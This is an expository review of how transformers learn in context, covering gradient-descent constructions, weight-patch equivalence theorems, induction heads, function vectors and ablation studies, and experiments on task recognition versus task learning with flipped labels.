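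Different procedures can give the same prediction, so experimenters have to compare predictions over many contexts to distinguish them. For these two examples, ridge regression with a penalty of 5 gives the same weight as the gradient step, w = 10 / (5 + 5) = 1, where the first 5 in the denominator is the sum of the squared inputs. With the example (1, 2) alone, the gradient step gives w = 0.2 and ridge regression gives 2 / (1 + 5), or about 0.33.

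Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training would find the constructed weights. They trained a single layer without softmax on regression problems with ten weights and ten examples. Apart from a difference of scale, the trained weights matched the constructed ones. The two layers also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than any in training. This is stronger evidence that they use the same method than equal success would be, because a different method would probably fail differently.

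The match has a mathematical explanation. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that for one layer of this kind nothing beats a single gradient step. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, studied a more general version in which the step is preconditioned, meaning that its size differs between directions. This helps when one input varies much more than another, because a step small enough for the first is too small for the second. According to the review *Context Collapse* (2026), they found that the best possible layer takes one such step, and that each layer in a stack can take one. A layer this limited has few good alternatives to gradient descent, so the fact that it learns gradient descent is weak evidence of what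 a large network would learn.

Deeper networks depart from ordinary gradient descent. The two-layer and five-layer networks that von Oswald and colleagues trained did better than two and five ordinary gradient steps, respectively. Their behaviour matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at every layer, so that a single step size suits more directions.

Ordinary transformers differ from these networks in other ways too, and the researchers tested several of them:

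- A single softmax head did not match gradient descent. Two heads did much better, because one can subtract most of the distortion that softmax adds to the other.
- Text puts an input and its output at separate positions, whereas the construction needs them together. A two-layer network trained on separate positions matched one gradient step, not two. Its first layer appeared to copy each output next to its input, leaving only the second for learning.
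- An MLP layer before attention can turn the inputs into features, so that the linear step fits curved relationships. The researchers showed this on sine waves, and *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes a related form of gradient descent for classification.

In principle, the use of features could extend the account to "big → grand". If earlier layers represented English and French words so that a linear map roughly linked them, later layers could fit that map from the pairs in the context. Von Oswald and colleagues, however, expected their results to explain only a limited part of a complex process in larger transformers.

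### A weight change that stands in for the context

The regression results require special weights and prompts made of examples. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that requires neither. The theorem concerns a transformer block, which is an attention layer followed by an MLP layer, and the matrix W that multiplies the MLP layer's input from the attention layer.

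Write A(x) for the attention output at the input x without the context, A(C, x) for the output with it, and δ = A(C, x) − A(x) for the change that the context makes. The theorem states that

block(C, x; W) = block(x; W + ΔW)

with ΔW = (W δ) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row and ‖A(x)‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A(x), which must not be zero. A block that reads the context gives the same output as a block that doesn't, provided that someone adds ΔW to the matrix of the second block.

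As a small check, let W be the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), and let A(x) = (1, 0) and A(C, x) = (1, 1). With the context, the MLP layer computes W(1, 1) = (2, 3). Without it, the layer computes W(1, 0) = (2, 0). The context changes the attention output by δ = (0, 1), so W δ = (0, 3). ΔW is the column W δ times the row A(x), divided by ‖A(x)‖² = 1, so its rows are (0, 0) and (3, 0). The new matrix W + ΔW has rows (2, 0) and (3, 3), and it maps (1, 0) to (2, 3), the same output that W gave with the context.

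A matrix made from one column and one row has rank 1, the simplest kind of change to a matrix. It affects an incoming vector in proportion to the vector's component along A(x), so it has no effect on perpendicular vectors. Other changes to W would produce the same output for this x, but Dherin and colleagues prove that theirs is the smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries.

The attention output also bypasses the MLP layer through the residual stream. To account for this, the full theorem adds δ to the constant vector, or bias, at the end of the block. Dherin and colleagues patched every layer of a ten-layer transformer trained on regression. The patched network without the context and the original network with it differed by about a millionth.

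Many current models have no such bias, so the proof did not cover them. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026) extended it to these models by changing other parameters instead. For Google's Gemma models, they apply rank-1 patches to two MLP matrices and also change a set of scaling factors. For Meta's Llama models, a rank-1 patch to the MLP layer's last matrix takes the place of the bias. For mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLP layers, they patch the layers in use. The general condition is that some parameters can compensate for a change in the MLP layer's input and others for a change in the block's output. It would fail for a block that normalized its output without adjustable scaling, but no real architecture does this.

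Goldwaser and colleagues tested the result on Gemma 3 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. One prompt asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. The original model read the prompt. The patched model received neither the prompt nor the words generated so far, because the patches replaced both. With 32-bit numbers, the two models chose the same token every time. With 16-bit numbers, they agreed on only 87.5% of tokens because the method sometimes divides by numbers close to zero. A more stable version of the patch restored full agreement. The method also worked for a prompt with an image on a larger Gemma model, and for text on Falcon, a model family with a different block design.

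To compute the patches, the researchers first ran the model with the full context and recorded the result at every layer. They then adjusted each layer to reproduce that result, and repeated this for every new token. The experiment confirms that the algebra holds in a real language model despite rounding errors. Because the patches were built from the model's response to the prompt, they did not predict that response.

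### An identity that also holds without learning

The theorem holds for every context and every set of weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. Such a network can't learn from examples in its context, yet a ΔW exists for it too. The small check above worked even though its matrix and vectors didn't represent anything. So the existence of an equivalent weight change can't explain why some models learn in context and others don't.

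The patch also differs from one input to the next. Suppose that the same context moves the attention output for another input from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The MLP layer should again produce (2, 3), but the patched matrix from the check turns (0, 1) into (0, 3), the same result as with no patch. This input needs a different patch, with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0). Ordinary training produces one set of weights for all inputs. The notation θ(c), which Yao and colleagues use for parameters adapted to a context, would have to become θ(C, x) here. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) combines the separate patches into a single reusable patch that approximates them.

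Dherin and colleagues also connect the patches to gradient descent. They add the tokens of the context one at a time and write each change in the patch as a gradient step:

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ − h ∇Lᵢ(Wᵢ)

Here h = 1 / ‖A(x)‖² is the step size, ∇ is the gradient, and Lᵢ is a loss, or measure of error, that differs for every token. They acknowledge that this form is an algebraic consequence of adding up changes, and that any sequence of updates can be written this way. For example, a move from 5 to 7 is a gradient step of size 1 on the loss −2w, and a move from 7 to 4 is one on the loss 3w. Someone who picks each loss after seeing the move can always find one that fits, whereas in ordinary training the loss comes first and determines the moves.

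For the authors, the informative part is the content of each step, which measures how much one more token changes the attention output. They offer three pieces of evidence that this sometimes amounts to learning. One is a proof that, for attention without softmax and with suitably chosen weights, the patch becomes exactly one gradient step on the squared error of the examples. This recovers the construction of von Oswald and colleagues and so connects the theorem to a case where learning was already established.

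The second piece of evidence is an experiment by Dherin and colleagues. They took a one-layer transformer trained on regression with two weights and fine-tuned its MLP matrix on the examples one by one. They also gave the original network the same examples as context and computed the patches. Test error fell similarly in both cases, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. Unlike the identity, this result was not guaranteed. But the network was tiny, it had been trained only on this kind of problem, and the researchers had tuned the step size for the fine-tuning.

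Finally, Dherin and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent network, which reads text in order and keeps a running summary. With attention, each further example changed the patch less, as it should when a learner settles on an answer, but with the recurrent network the changes stayed erratic. They think this explains why recurrent networks are worse at learning in context. It can't be the whole explanation, because an LSTM, which is also recurrent, did better than the transformers on the synthetic documents of Xie and colleagues.

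Goldwaser and colleagues make much the same distinction. They write that being able to compress a context into weights doesn't imply that a transformer runs this learning algorithm when it processes text.

### Comparisons with pretrained language models

Whether models trained on ordinary text use gradient descent to learn from their context is a separate question. Dai and colleagues argued that they do, reporting that examples in the context shift a GPT model's activations in much the same way as fine-tuning on those examples. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on six text-classification datasets, using the same kind of model, with 1.3 billion parameters.

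Deutch and colleagues found a flaw in one of the original measures, which rescaled the activations before computing how they had changed. This rescaling can give two random, unrelated changes a similarity of 0.25, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in direction. Without it, the average similarity between the changes from context and those from fine-tuning fell from 0.19 to 0.10. They then ran the test on untrained networks, which can't learn in context and so should score lower if the measure detects learning. On a set of film reviews, the untrained network scored 0.09 and the trained one 0.05.

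The control is weaker evidence against a resemblance to fine-tuning on a second measure, which compares changes in the attention scores. On one dataset the trained network scored 0.31 and the untrained one 0.05, but the untrained network scored slightly higher on two others. Attention may shift somewhat as it does in fine-tuning, but the resemblance is weak and uneven.

Deutch and colleagues also give a structural reason to expect a poor match. In a forward pass, the context can affect a layer only through that layer and the ones before it. Fine-tuning adjusts each layer according to the error at the network's output, so the adjustment also depends on later layers. They therefore devised a version of gradient descent that trains each layer on its own prediction of the next token. This raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 on the corrected measure and from 0.27 to 0.34 on attention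 scores, but both are still low.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object to the inference from small networks to large ones. The claim that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent on a given task is about what the architecture can express. It is far weaker than the claim that any model trained on natural text does so on any task. The regression studies don't support the stronger claim, because their networks were trained on the same kind of problem that the researchers later used to test them.

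Shen and colleagues also object that the layer of von Oswald and colleagues divides by the number of examples, and it is unclear how a layer with fixed weights would obtain that number. Without the division, showing each example in the table three times would raise w after one layer from 1 to 3 and the prediction from 3 to 9. They also note that more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed query and key matrices would be zero at the size of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, while the real matrices are much denser. This objection is weaker, because only the product of these matrices matters, and two dense matrices can have a sparse product.

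Their argument from order has a similar limit. Gradient descent on a whole batch adds up the errors of all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but language models often respond differently to the same examples in a different order. This rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent, but not with a procedure that takes one example at a time. With a step size of 0.5, such a procedure ends at w = 2.5 after (1, 2) and then (1, 4), but at w = 2 if the order is reversed.

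Their direct comparisons are independent of these arguments. On LLaMA-7B, they found that examples in the context and gradient descent on the same examples changed the model's output probabilities differently. The difference varied with the dataset and the number of examples, and it remained when they fine-tuned only selected parts of the model. They concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent is still an open hypothesis.

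These comparisons are evidence mainly against the idea that a context imitates fine-tuning of the language model itself. Deutch and colleagues point out that the regression studies use "gradient descent" in a different sense, to mean fitting a small model inside the activations. A language model could do that without resembling its own fine-tuned version. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) reports that pretrained language models can do regression well from examples in their prompts, but describes the extent to which they use gradient descent as debated. Researchers could give these models regression prompts and look for fitted weights in their activations, using the kind of probe that Akyürek and colleagues used on small networks.

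## The view that context switches on mechanisms the model already has

Researchers using the Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts start from a model's predictions and look for a computation that would produce them. Others look inside the network for the parts that respond to the context, change those parts, and record how the output changes. Much of this work suggests that the weights θ already contain procedures for translating, giving antonyms or naming capitals, and that the context C produces a signal that determines which of them runs.

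### How an induction head continues a pattern

The best-understood of these parts is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues discovered in transformers with only two attention layers. It makes a token more likely to have the same successor as last time. In the text "Mrs Dursley smiled. Mrs", with each word as one token, it works like this:

1. In an early layer, a separate head, the previous-token head, copies information one position forward. At "Dursley", it adds a record to the residual stream that the preceding token was "Mrs".
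2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "Mrs" and compares it with the keys at earlier positions. These keys come from the record of the preceding token, so the best match is at "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies the value at "Dursley" to the current position, which raises the score for "Dursley" as the next token.

The process needs two layers because "Dursley" and the second "Mrs" have no information in common until the first layer has run (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025).

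The mechanism does not depend on what the tokens mean, so it also works on meaningless sequences, which researchers use to find induction heads. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a model the same list of 1,000 common tokens twice in a row. A head's induction score is the average share of attention that goes from a token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. A perfect induction head would score 1. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.01 for a random head.

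Literal copying can't produce "chaud" after "big → grand, cat → chat, hot →", because "chaud" appears nowhere in the context. An induction head at the final arrow would instead raise the scores of "grand" and "chat", the words that followed the earlier arrows. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) suggested that similar circuits also work on approximate matches, so that a token resembling an earlier one leads to a prediction resembling what followed the earlier one. The paper proposed that such circuits account for most in-context learning in large models.

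### The evidence of 2022

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, which shows how much a longer context helps prediction in general. In transformers with more than one layer, this difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 during a short stretch of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then hardly changed. A difference of 0.4 means that the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

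Induction heads formed in the same stretch of training. The models' predictions also changed as one would expect from copying. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, and worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Some other ability that needs two layers could have formed at the same time as induction heads, so Olsson and colleagues also altered attention to let a key include information about the preceding token, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer transformers, which otherwise gain little from a longer context, then gained more, and deeper ones improved earlier in training. In small transformers without MLP layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the gain from context. Olsson and colleagues did not run removal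 tests on their largest models and described the evidence there as correlational.

### Moving a task from one run to another

In 2023, two groups found that they could take the effect of a set of examples out of one forward pass and put it into another. Hendel, Geva and Globerson, in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a capable model completes with "Yellow". To extract the task, they replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word, ran the model on "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", and saved the residual stream vector at the last arrow after a middle layer. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the vector at the arrow, after the same layer, with the saved one.

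The saved vector can't contain anything about corn, and the layers after the overwritten one have no access to the examples. If the model still outputs "Yellow", the vector must have carried the task. In symbols, the experiment tests whether

M(x | C; θ) ≈ f(x; v(C), θ)

where v(C) is the task vector and f is the model running on x alone with v(C) inserted.

Hendel and colleagues tried this on 18 simple tasks and seven open models with up to 30 billion parameters. With the vector in place of the examples, the models kept around 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt, compared with 10–20% with neither examples nor vector. In another test, the researchers put examples of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector for a different task. When the examples turned "go" into "went" and the vector was for turning "go" into "going", the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the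 time. In two other pairs of tasks, the model performed the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the signal to particular attention heads. They ran the model on many prompts for a task and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompts no longer showed a task. They reran the model on these prompts, replacing one head's output at a time with its saved average, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they kept the ten of 448 heads with the largest average effect. The sum of those heads' average outputs is the function vector. To use it, they add it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers.

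| Model | Prompt | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J | shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The figures are averages over six tasks and count only questions that the model answers correctly after ten proper examples, so they show roughly how much of the examples' effect the vector restores. The vectors also work in ordinary prose. GPT-J continues 'The word "daily" means' with "every day", but with the English–French vector added it continues with "tous les jours".

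These results are the best evidence that the context selects a procedure rather than supplying one. The same vector works for every input and is far too small to hold a dictionary, so the French words must come from θ. The vector also doesn't simply shift each word to its answer. The same shift would have to take "hot" to "cold" and "cold" to "hot", so applying it twice would return to "hot", which is possible only if the shift is zero. Todd and colleagues also found that adding the vector in late layers has little effect, as expected if it works by triggering computations in the layers that follow.

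The vectors also combine to some extent. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "copy the last item of a list", added the one for "give the capital of the first country", and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". The resulting vector made GPT-J name the capital of the last country with 60% accuracy, compared with 32% from ten examples of that task. The same arithmetic for translating the last word into French gave 6%.

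### Which heads matter

The heads that carry function vectors and the induction heads are both candidates for what drives in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on both mechanisms, then ablated (disabled) between 1% and 20% of heads, starting with the highest scores, by replacing each head's output with its average across tasks. They measured the resulting accuracy on 19 language tasks with ten examples per prompt.

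In the first test, removing either kind of head reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing function-vector heads had the larger effect. However, a head's induction and function-vector scores are correlated. Few heads ranked in the top 2% on both, and in seven models none did, but the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than about 90% of all heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test, keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it greatly. The two kinds of head were about equally important only in the smallest model.

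The conflict with the 2022 results comes mostly from the choice of measure. Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for the loss difference between the 50th and 500th tokens in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models got larger. Copying helps to predict the names and phrases that recur in a long text, but it helps much less with predicting an antonym that hasn't appeared yet.

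The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Their score measures how much a head helps the model answer few-shot prompts correctly, while the induction score measures only where a head attends in random text. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by computing the scores on tasks that were not in the test, but heads that help on some few-shot tasks are still likely to help on others.

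In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablations on a standard 3-billion-parameter model and two variants, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. They grew one variant from four layers to 36 by duplicating layers during training. The other variant runs a block of eight layers twice. In all three models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads caused the larger drop in the gain between early and late tokens. But removing many induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the two variants than in the standard model. In the grown model, the twelve strongest induction heads all descended from four heads in the original small network. How much a model relies on each kind of head therefore depends partly on how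 it was built.

How much induction heads matter also depends on the task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences. Disabling the induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance and severely hurt one with 3 billion, while disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. MLP layers can matter too. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that disabling the MLP layer next to the strongest induction head harmed copying at least as much as disabling the head itself.

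One of the two mechanisms may develop from the other. In training snapshots of the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but no induction heads had started out as function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning to copy helps a model develop the more abstract mechanism, though they note that this doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score.

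### What an intervention can establish

A behavioural test can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same outputs. A probe can show that the activations contain information, but the network may not use it. An intervention changes one part while the text stays the same, so any change in the output must come from changing that part. When Hendel and colleagues paired examples of one task with the vector of another, the model's answers mostly matched the vector's task. No choice of prompt could have shown this, because in an ordinary run the examples and the vector always correspond to the same task.

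Inserting a vector shows that the vector is enough to make the model perform a task, whereas removing attention heads tests whether the model normally depends on them. Removal results are harder to interpret because later parts of the network can compensate for a missing head. A small effect may mean that the head does little or that other heads took over.

Heads with opposing effects can also hide each other's influence when they are removed together. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on prompts that label pairs of numbers A or B according to an unstated rule, such as whether their sum exceeds 7. Among the heads that responded to the examples, some supported the correct label ("writers") and others suppressed it ("cancellers"). Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the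 smallest model, on one family of rules, removing the writers lowered the log-odds of the correct label by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised them by 0.29. Removing both groups had almost no effect, so someone who ran only that test could have concluded that neither group mattered. Removing induction heads in larger models may have a weak effect for a similar reason, though nobody has shown this.

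The effect of removing the writers also depends on the method. In one of Wang's models, setting the writers' outputs to zero lowered accuracy on a second family of rules from 54.6% to 31.2%, while replacing them with their average outputs raised it to 63.4%. The models were barely better than chance at these tasks before any removal, so the results are better evidence about the pitfalls of ablation than about how capable models work.

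Another limit is that a function vector contains information about the language and format of the prompts as well as the task. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms, from Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters. They used open-ended English prompts, open-ended prompts in another language, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular. In one test with the input "salty", the antonym vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts favoured the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly favoured an opening bracket.

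A largely separate set of heads represented the relation similarly in every format. Vectors from these heads favoured "sweet" whichever format they came from, but their effects were generally weaker. Todd and colleagues had found that function vectors worked across 20 prompt templates, at 40% accuracy without examples, but those templates differed only in details such as prefixes and separators. So the signal the model uses seems to be closer to "answer this kind of prompt in this way" than to the abstract idea of an antonym.

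Most of the tasks in this research are also very simple. Hendel and colleagues studied only single-token answers and expected that harder tasks might need more than one vector. They also didn't explain how the network computes or uses the vector. The head-removal studies described here tested models with at most 7 billion parameters, 4% of the size of GPT-3.

### How the three accounts fit together

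Hendel and colleagues divide the forward pass into a "learning algorithm", which turns the examples into a vector, and a "rule application", which uses the vector to answer the question. This division leaves open how the learning algorithm works. The early layers might compute the vector by weighing evidence about the task, by fitting a small model to the examples, or by some cruder method that gives similar results.

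Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied how the function vector forms, mainly in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. They blocked attention so that the last token could draw on only one example at a time, and extracted a function vector for each example. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector from the full prompt, and inserting the sum restored most of the full vector's effect. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) had conjectured that task vectors are weighted sums of this kind. When some examples fitted several rules and others fitted only one, the function-vector heads gave more attention to the unambiguous examples. This difference grew when examples could draw on earlier ones.

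A Bayesian predictor would treat them in roughly the same way. In the "hot" example, a pair that fitted both tasks equally well would leave the log-odds unchanged. The resemblance isn't exact, because a head's attention proportions sum to one, so it averages over positions instead of adding them up. Three equally good examples would give the same average as one, unless attention also moved to them from other parts of the prompt. Researchers can check the match directly in small transformers trained on artificial sequences. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced circuits in such models that behave like particular Bayesian predictors.

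Some of these mechanisms resemble ones found in work on the learning account. A previous-token head does much the same job as the first layer of von Oswald and colleagues' two-layer network, which appeared to combine each output with its input. The fitted weights that Akyürek and colleagues recovered from a transformer's activations are similar to a task vector, since they summarise the examples in a form that later layers can apply to a new input. But those weights can describe a linear rule that never occurred in training, whereas the function vector for French works only because the French words are already in θ.

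## Does the model learn a new task or recognise an old one?

A context C might adapt a model by selecting a task that the model learned in pretraining, or by causing it to learn a new mapping from inputs to outputs. Researchers call these task recognition and task learning, respectively.

The gradient-descent account describes task learning, while the work on function vectors mostly points to recognition. The Bayesian account is compatible with either, depending on the prior. If the prior covers a few familiar tasks, the context can only shift weight among them, which is recognition. But when the prior covers every possible linear rule, picking one out amounts to learning it.

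Ordinary examples can't show whether a model is learning a new task or recognising an old one. A model that sorts film reviews correctly may have learned how from the labels in its context, or it may be using the meaning of "positive" it learned in training. Researchers therefore change the labels and measure how often the model still gives the ordinary answer or, when the labels are made up, the matching made-up label.

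| Labels in the examples | A model that only recognises | A model that only learns |
|---|---|---|
| correct | accurate | accurate |
| random | accurate | about chance |
| reversed | accurate | consistently wrong |
| made up ("foo", "bar") | about chance | accurate |

A Bayesian predictor could fall anywhere between these extremes. Suppose its prior odds are 999 to 1 against reversed labels, and each example is nine times as likely under the mapping it fits as under the other. Four reversed examples then make the reversed mapping more likely, because 9⁴ is 6,561, which is greater than 999. But sixteen examples with random labels, eight right and eight wrong, leave the odds unchanged. High accuracy after random labels is therefore compatible with a model that takes full account of every label.

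### Random and reversed labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known test with random labels in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They used six language models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and scored each in two ways, so the paper counts 12 models. The 26 datasets covered classification and multiple choice, though the two largest models ran on only six of them. Each prompt had 16 examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered nearly every model's score by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

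Other changes reduced performance more. It fell by 3 to 16 points in most settings when the researchers replaced the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere, and by 5 to 16 points under the usual scoring method when they replaced the labels with random English words. The examples evidently helped by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible. This may also be why GPT-J did much better with Todd and colleagues' shuffled examples than with none.

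Min and colleagues concluded that models rely on the pairing of inputs and labels much less than people had assumed. But the pairing had some effect even in their own data. GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong, although it still did better than with no examples.

A year later, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed the labels instead, so that the examples consistently supported the opposite mapping. They used 16 examples per class and averaged the results over six two-way tasks, such as telling praise from complaint. As the share of reversed labels rose from none to all, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. If the model had reversed all its answers, its accuracy would have been 9.7%. The accuracy of small models barely changed. GPT-3's accuracy fell no further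 than about chance, even at 175 billion parameters, so reversed examples could cancel the model's usual associations without replacing them.

With the labels "foo" and "bar", small models lost much of their accuracy, while large models lost very little. On one test of whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM stayed near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and scored well above chance only at 540 billion. Wei and colleagues inferred that the ability to override what labels usually mean emerges as models get larger.

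*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, a theoretical study from 2024, argues instead that larger models pick up more of the hidden features in their examples, so noise distracts them more easily. That could explain a fall to chance, but 22.5% is far below chance, and a model can only score that low by following the reversed labels.

The models differed in post-training as well as size. With reversed labels, PaLM's accuracy fell to as low as 31%, but the accuracy of versions given instruction tuning, a kind of post-training, never fell below chance. The same tuning made them better with "foo" and "bar". Yet text-davinci-002, which reversed its answers most readily, had also received post-training of this kind. The details of that training presumably matter, and OpenAI never published the model's size.

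### Retests on newer models

Later experiments support the general picture but cast doubt on a sharp size threshold. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks. On film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B scored 90.4% without examples, 92.5% with eight correct ones and 47.4% with eight reversed ones. With the reversed examples, it lost the ordinary mapping without adopting the reversed one. The paper treats this as a fundamental limit and cites an "override rate" of exactly zero, but that rate counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, so no model could score above zero.

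The same data suggest a more ordinary explanation, that eight examples were too few. One reversed example lowered scores on sentiment tasks by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered them by more than 40, with no sign of levelling off. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a language model eventually reversed sentiment labels in financial text, though it needed many more examples to do this than to adopt a persona. A formula that treats each example as a Bayesian update predicted the model's behaviour on held-out cases with a correlation of 0.96.

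Even very small models can shift towards the reversed labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) scored models against these labels and found that, on tasks where the prompt contains the information needed, all of them improved with examples. The models tested included some with about 1.3 billion parameters, some of which have no attention layers.

The choice of examples also matters. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked models to sort political texts into categories, then swapped the category names. When they changed only the written definitions, Mistral 7B followed the new definition for 11% of protest reports and kept the original label for 56%. In another test, they gave the model the labelled texts most similar to each new text as examples. When the definitions were new but the examples kept their old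 labels, Mistral scored at most 0.025 on the new mapping, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they relabelled the same examples to match the new definitions, it scored between 0.49 and 0.70, not far below its 0.55 to 0.77 on the original mapping.

A 7-billion-parameter model can therefore adopt a scrambled set of labels from 20 examples or fewer. It may not need to learn a general rule to do so, and much of the apparent learning could be copying from the nearest example. With the original labels, a simple vote among the labels of the chosen examples, without a language model, achieved 74–93% of the improvement that examples brought on two of the three datasets.

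Overriding a habit is also different from learning something new. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested two models with about 30 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, on pictures that contradict common knowledge. On counting questions, the models often gave the right answer almost no probability without examples, and a much higher probability with 16 examples. But these models could surely count before they saw the examples. The examples may have only made clear that the models should answer from the picture rather than from general knowledge, which is closer to recognition.

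### Networks whose training tasks are known

These experiments cannot show that a mapping was new to the model, because nobody has checked its pretraining text for every variant of the task. Gibson and colleagues avoided this problem by training small transformers on data they had generated themselves. Their sequences come from Markov chains, in which a table gives the probability of each next state given the current one. They drew K such tables at random for ten states and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences from these K chains. They could then test it on chains they knew it had not been trained on.

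A network can predict such a sequence well in two ways. Suppose there are only two states, A and B, and training contained two chains, one that switches state with probability 0.9 and one that switches with probability 0.1. After "A B A", which contains two switches, the first chain is 81 times as likely as the second, so a network that recognises chains would give B a probability of 0.89. A network that estimates the chain from the sequence alone has only one transition out of A to use. If it estimates cautiously by adding one to each count, it would give B a probability of 0.67.

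Recognition needs less context but fails on unfamiliar chains. If a new chain switches with probability 0.6, the estimate approaches 0.6 as the sequence gets longer. The recognising network instead assigns more and more probability to the frequent switcher and keeps predicting 0.9.

A network can base either method on how often single states occur or on which state follows which. In "A B A B A B A", the single-state counts favour A as the next state, while the transitions favour B, which has followed every earlier A. For each of the four resulting strategies, Gibson and colleagues found a phase of training or a range of K in which the network's predictions match it.

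| | Single states | Pairs of neighbouring states |
|---|---|---|
| Generalises | predicts each state as often as it has occurred | predicts what has followed the current state so far |
| Memorises | identifies a training chain from state frequencies | identifies a training chain from its transitions |

To find the circuits behind these strategies, the researchers cut one connection at a time by replacing its signal with the signal's average, and measured how the predictions changed. The circuit that estimates an unseen chain from pairs is an induction head that averages over all earlier matches. In "A B A C A B A", the states that followed A are B, C and B, so the circuit gives B about two thirds of the probability and C one third.

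The circuit that recognises a known chain works differently:

1. The first attention layer brings the previous state to each position, and the first MLP layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector.
2. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence. The result is a task vector that identifies the chain.
3. The second MLP layer combines the task vector with the current state and produces the next-state probabilities for that chain, which it has stored in its weights.

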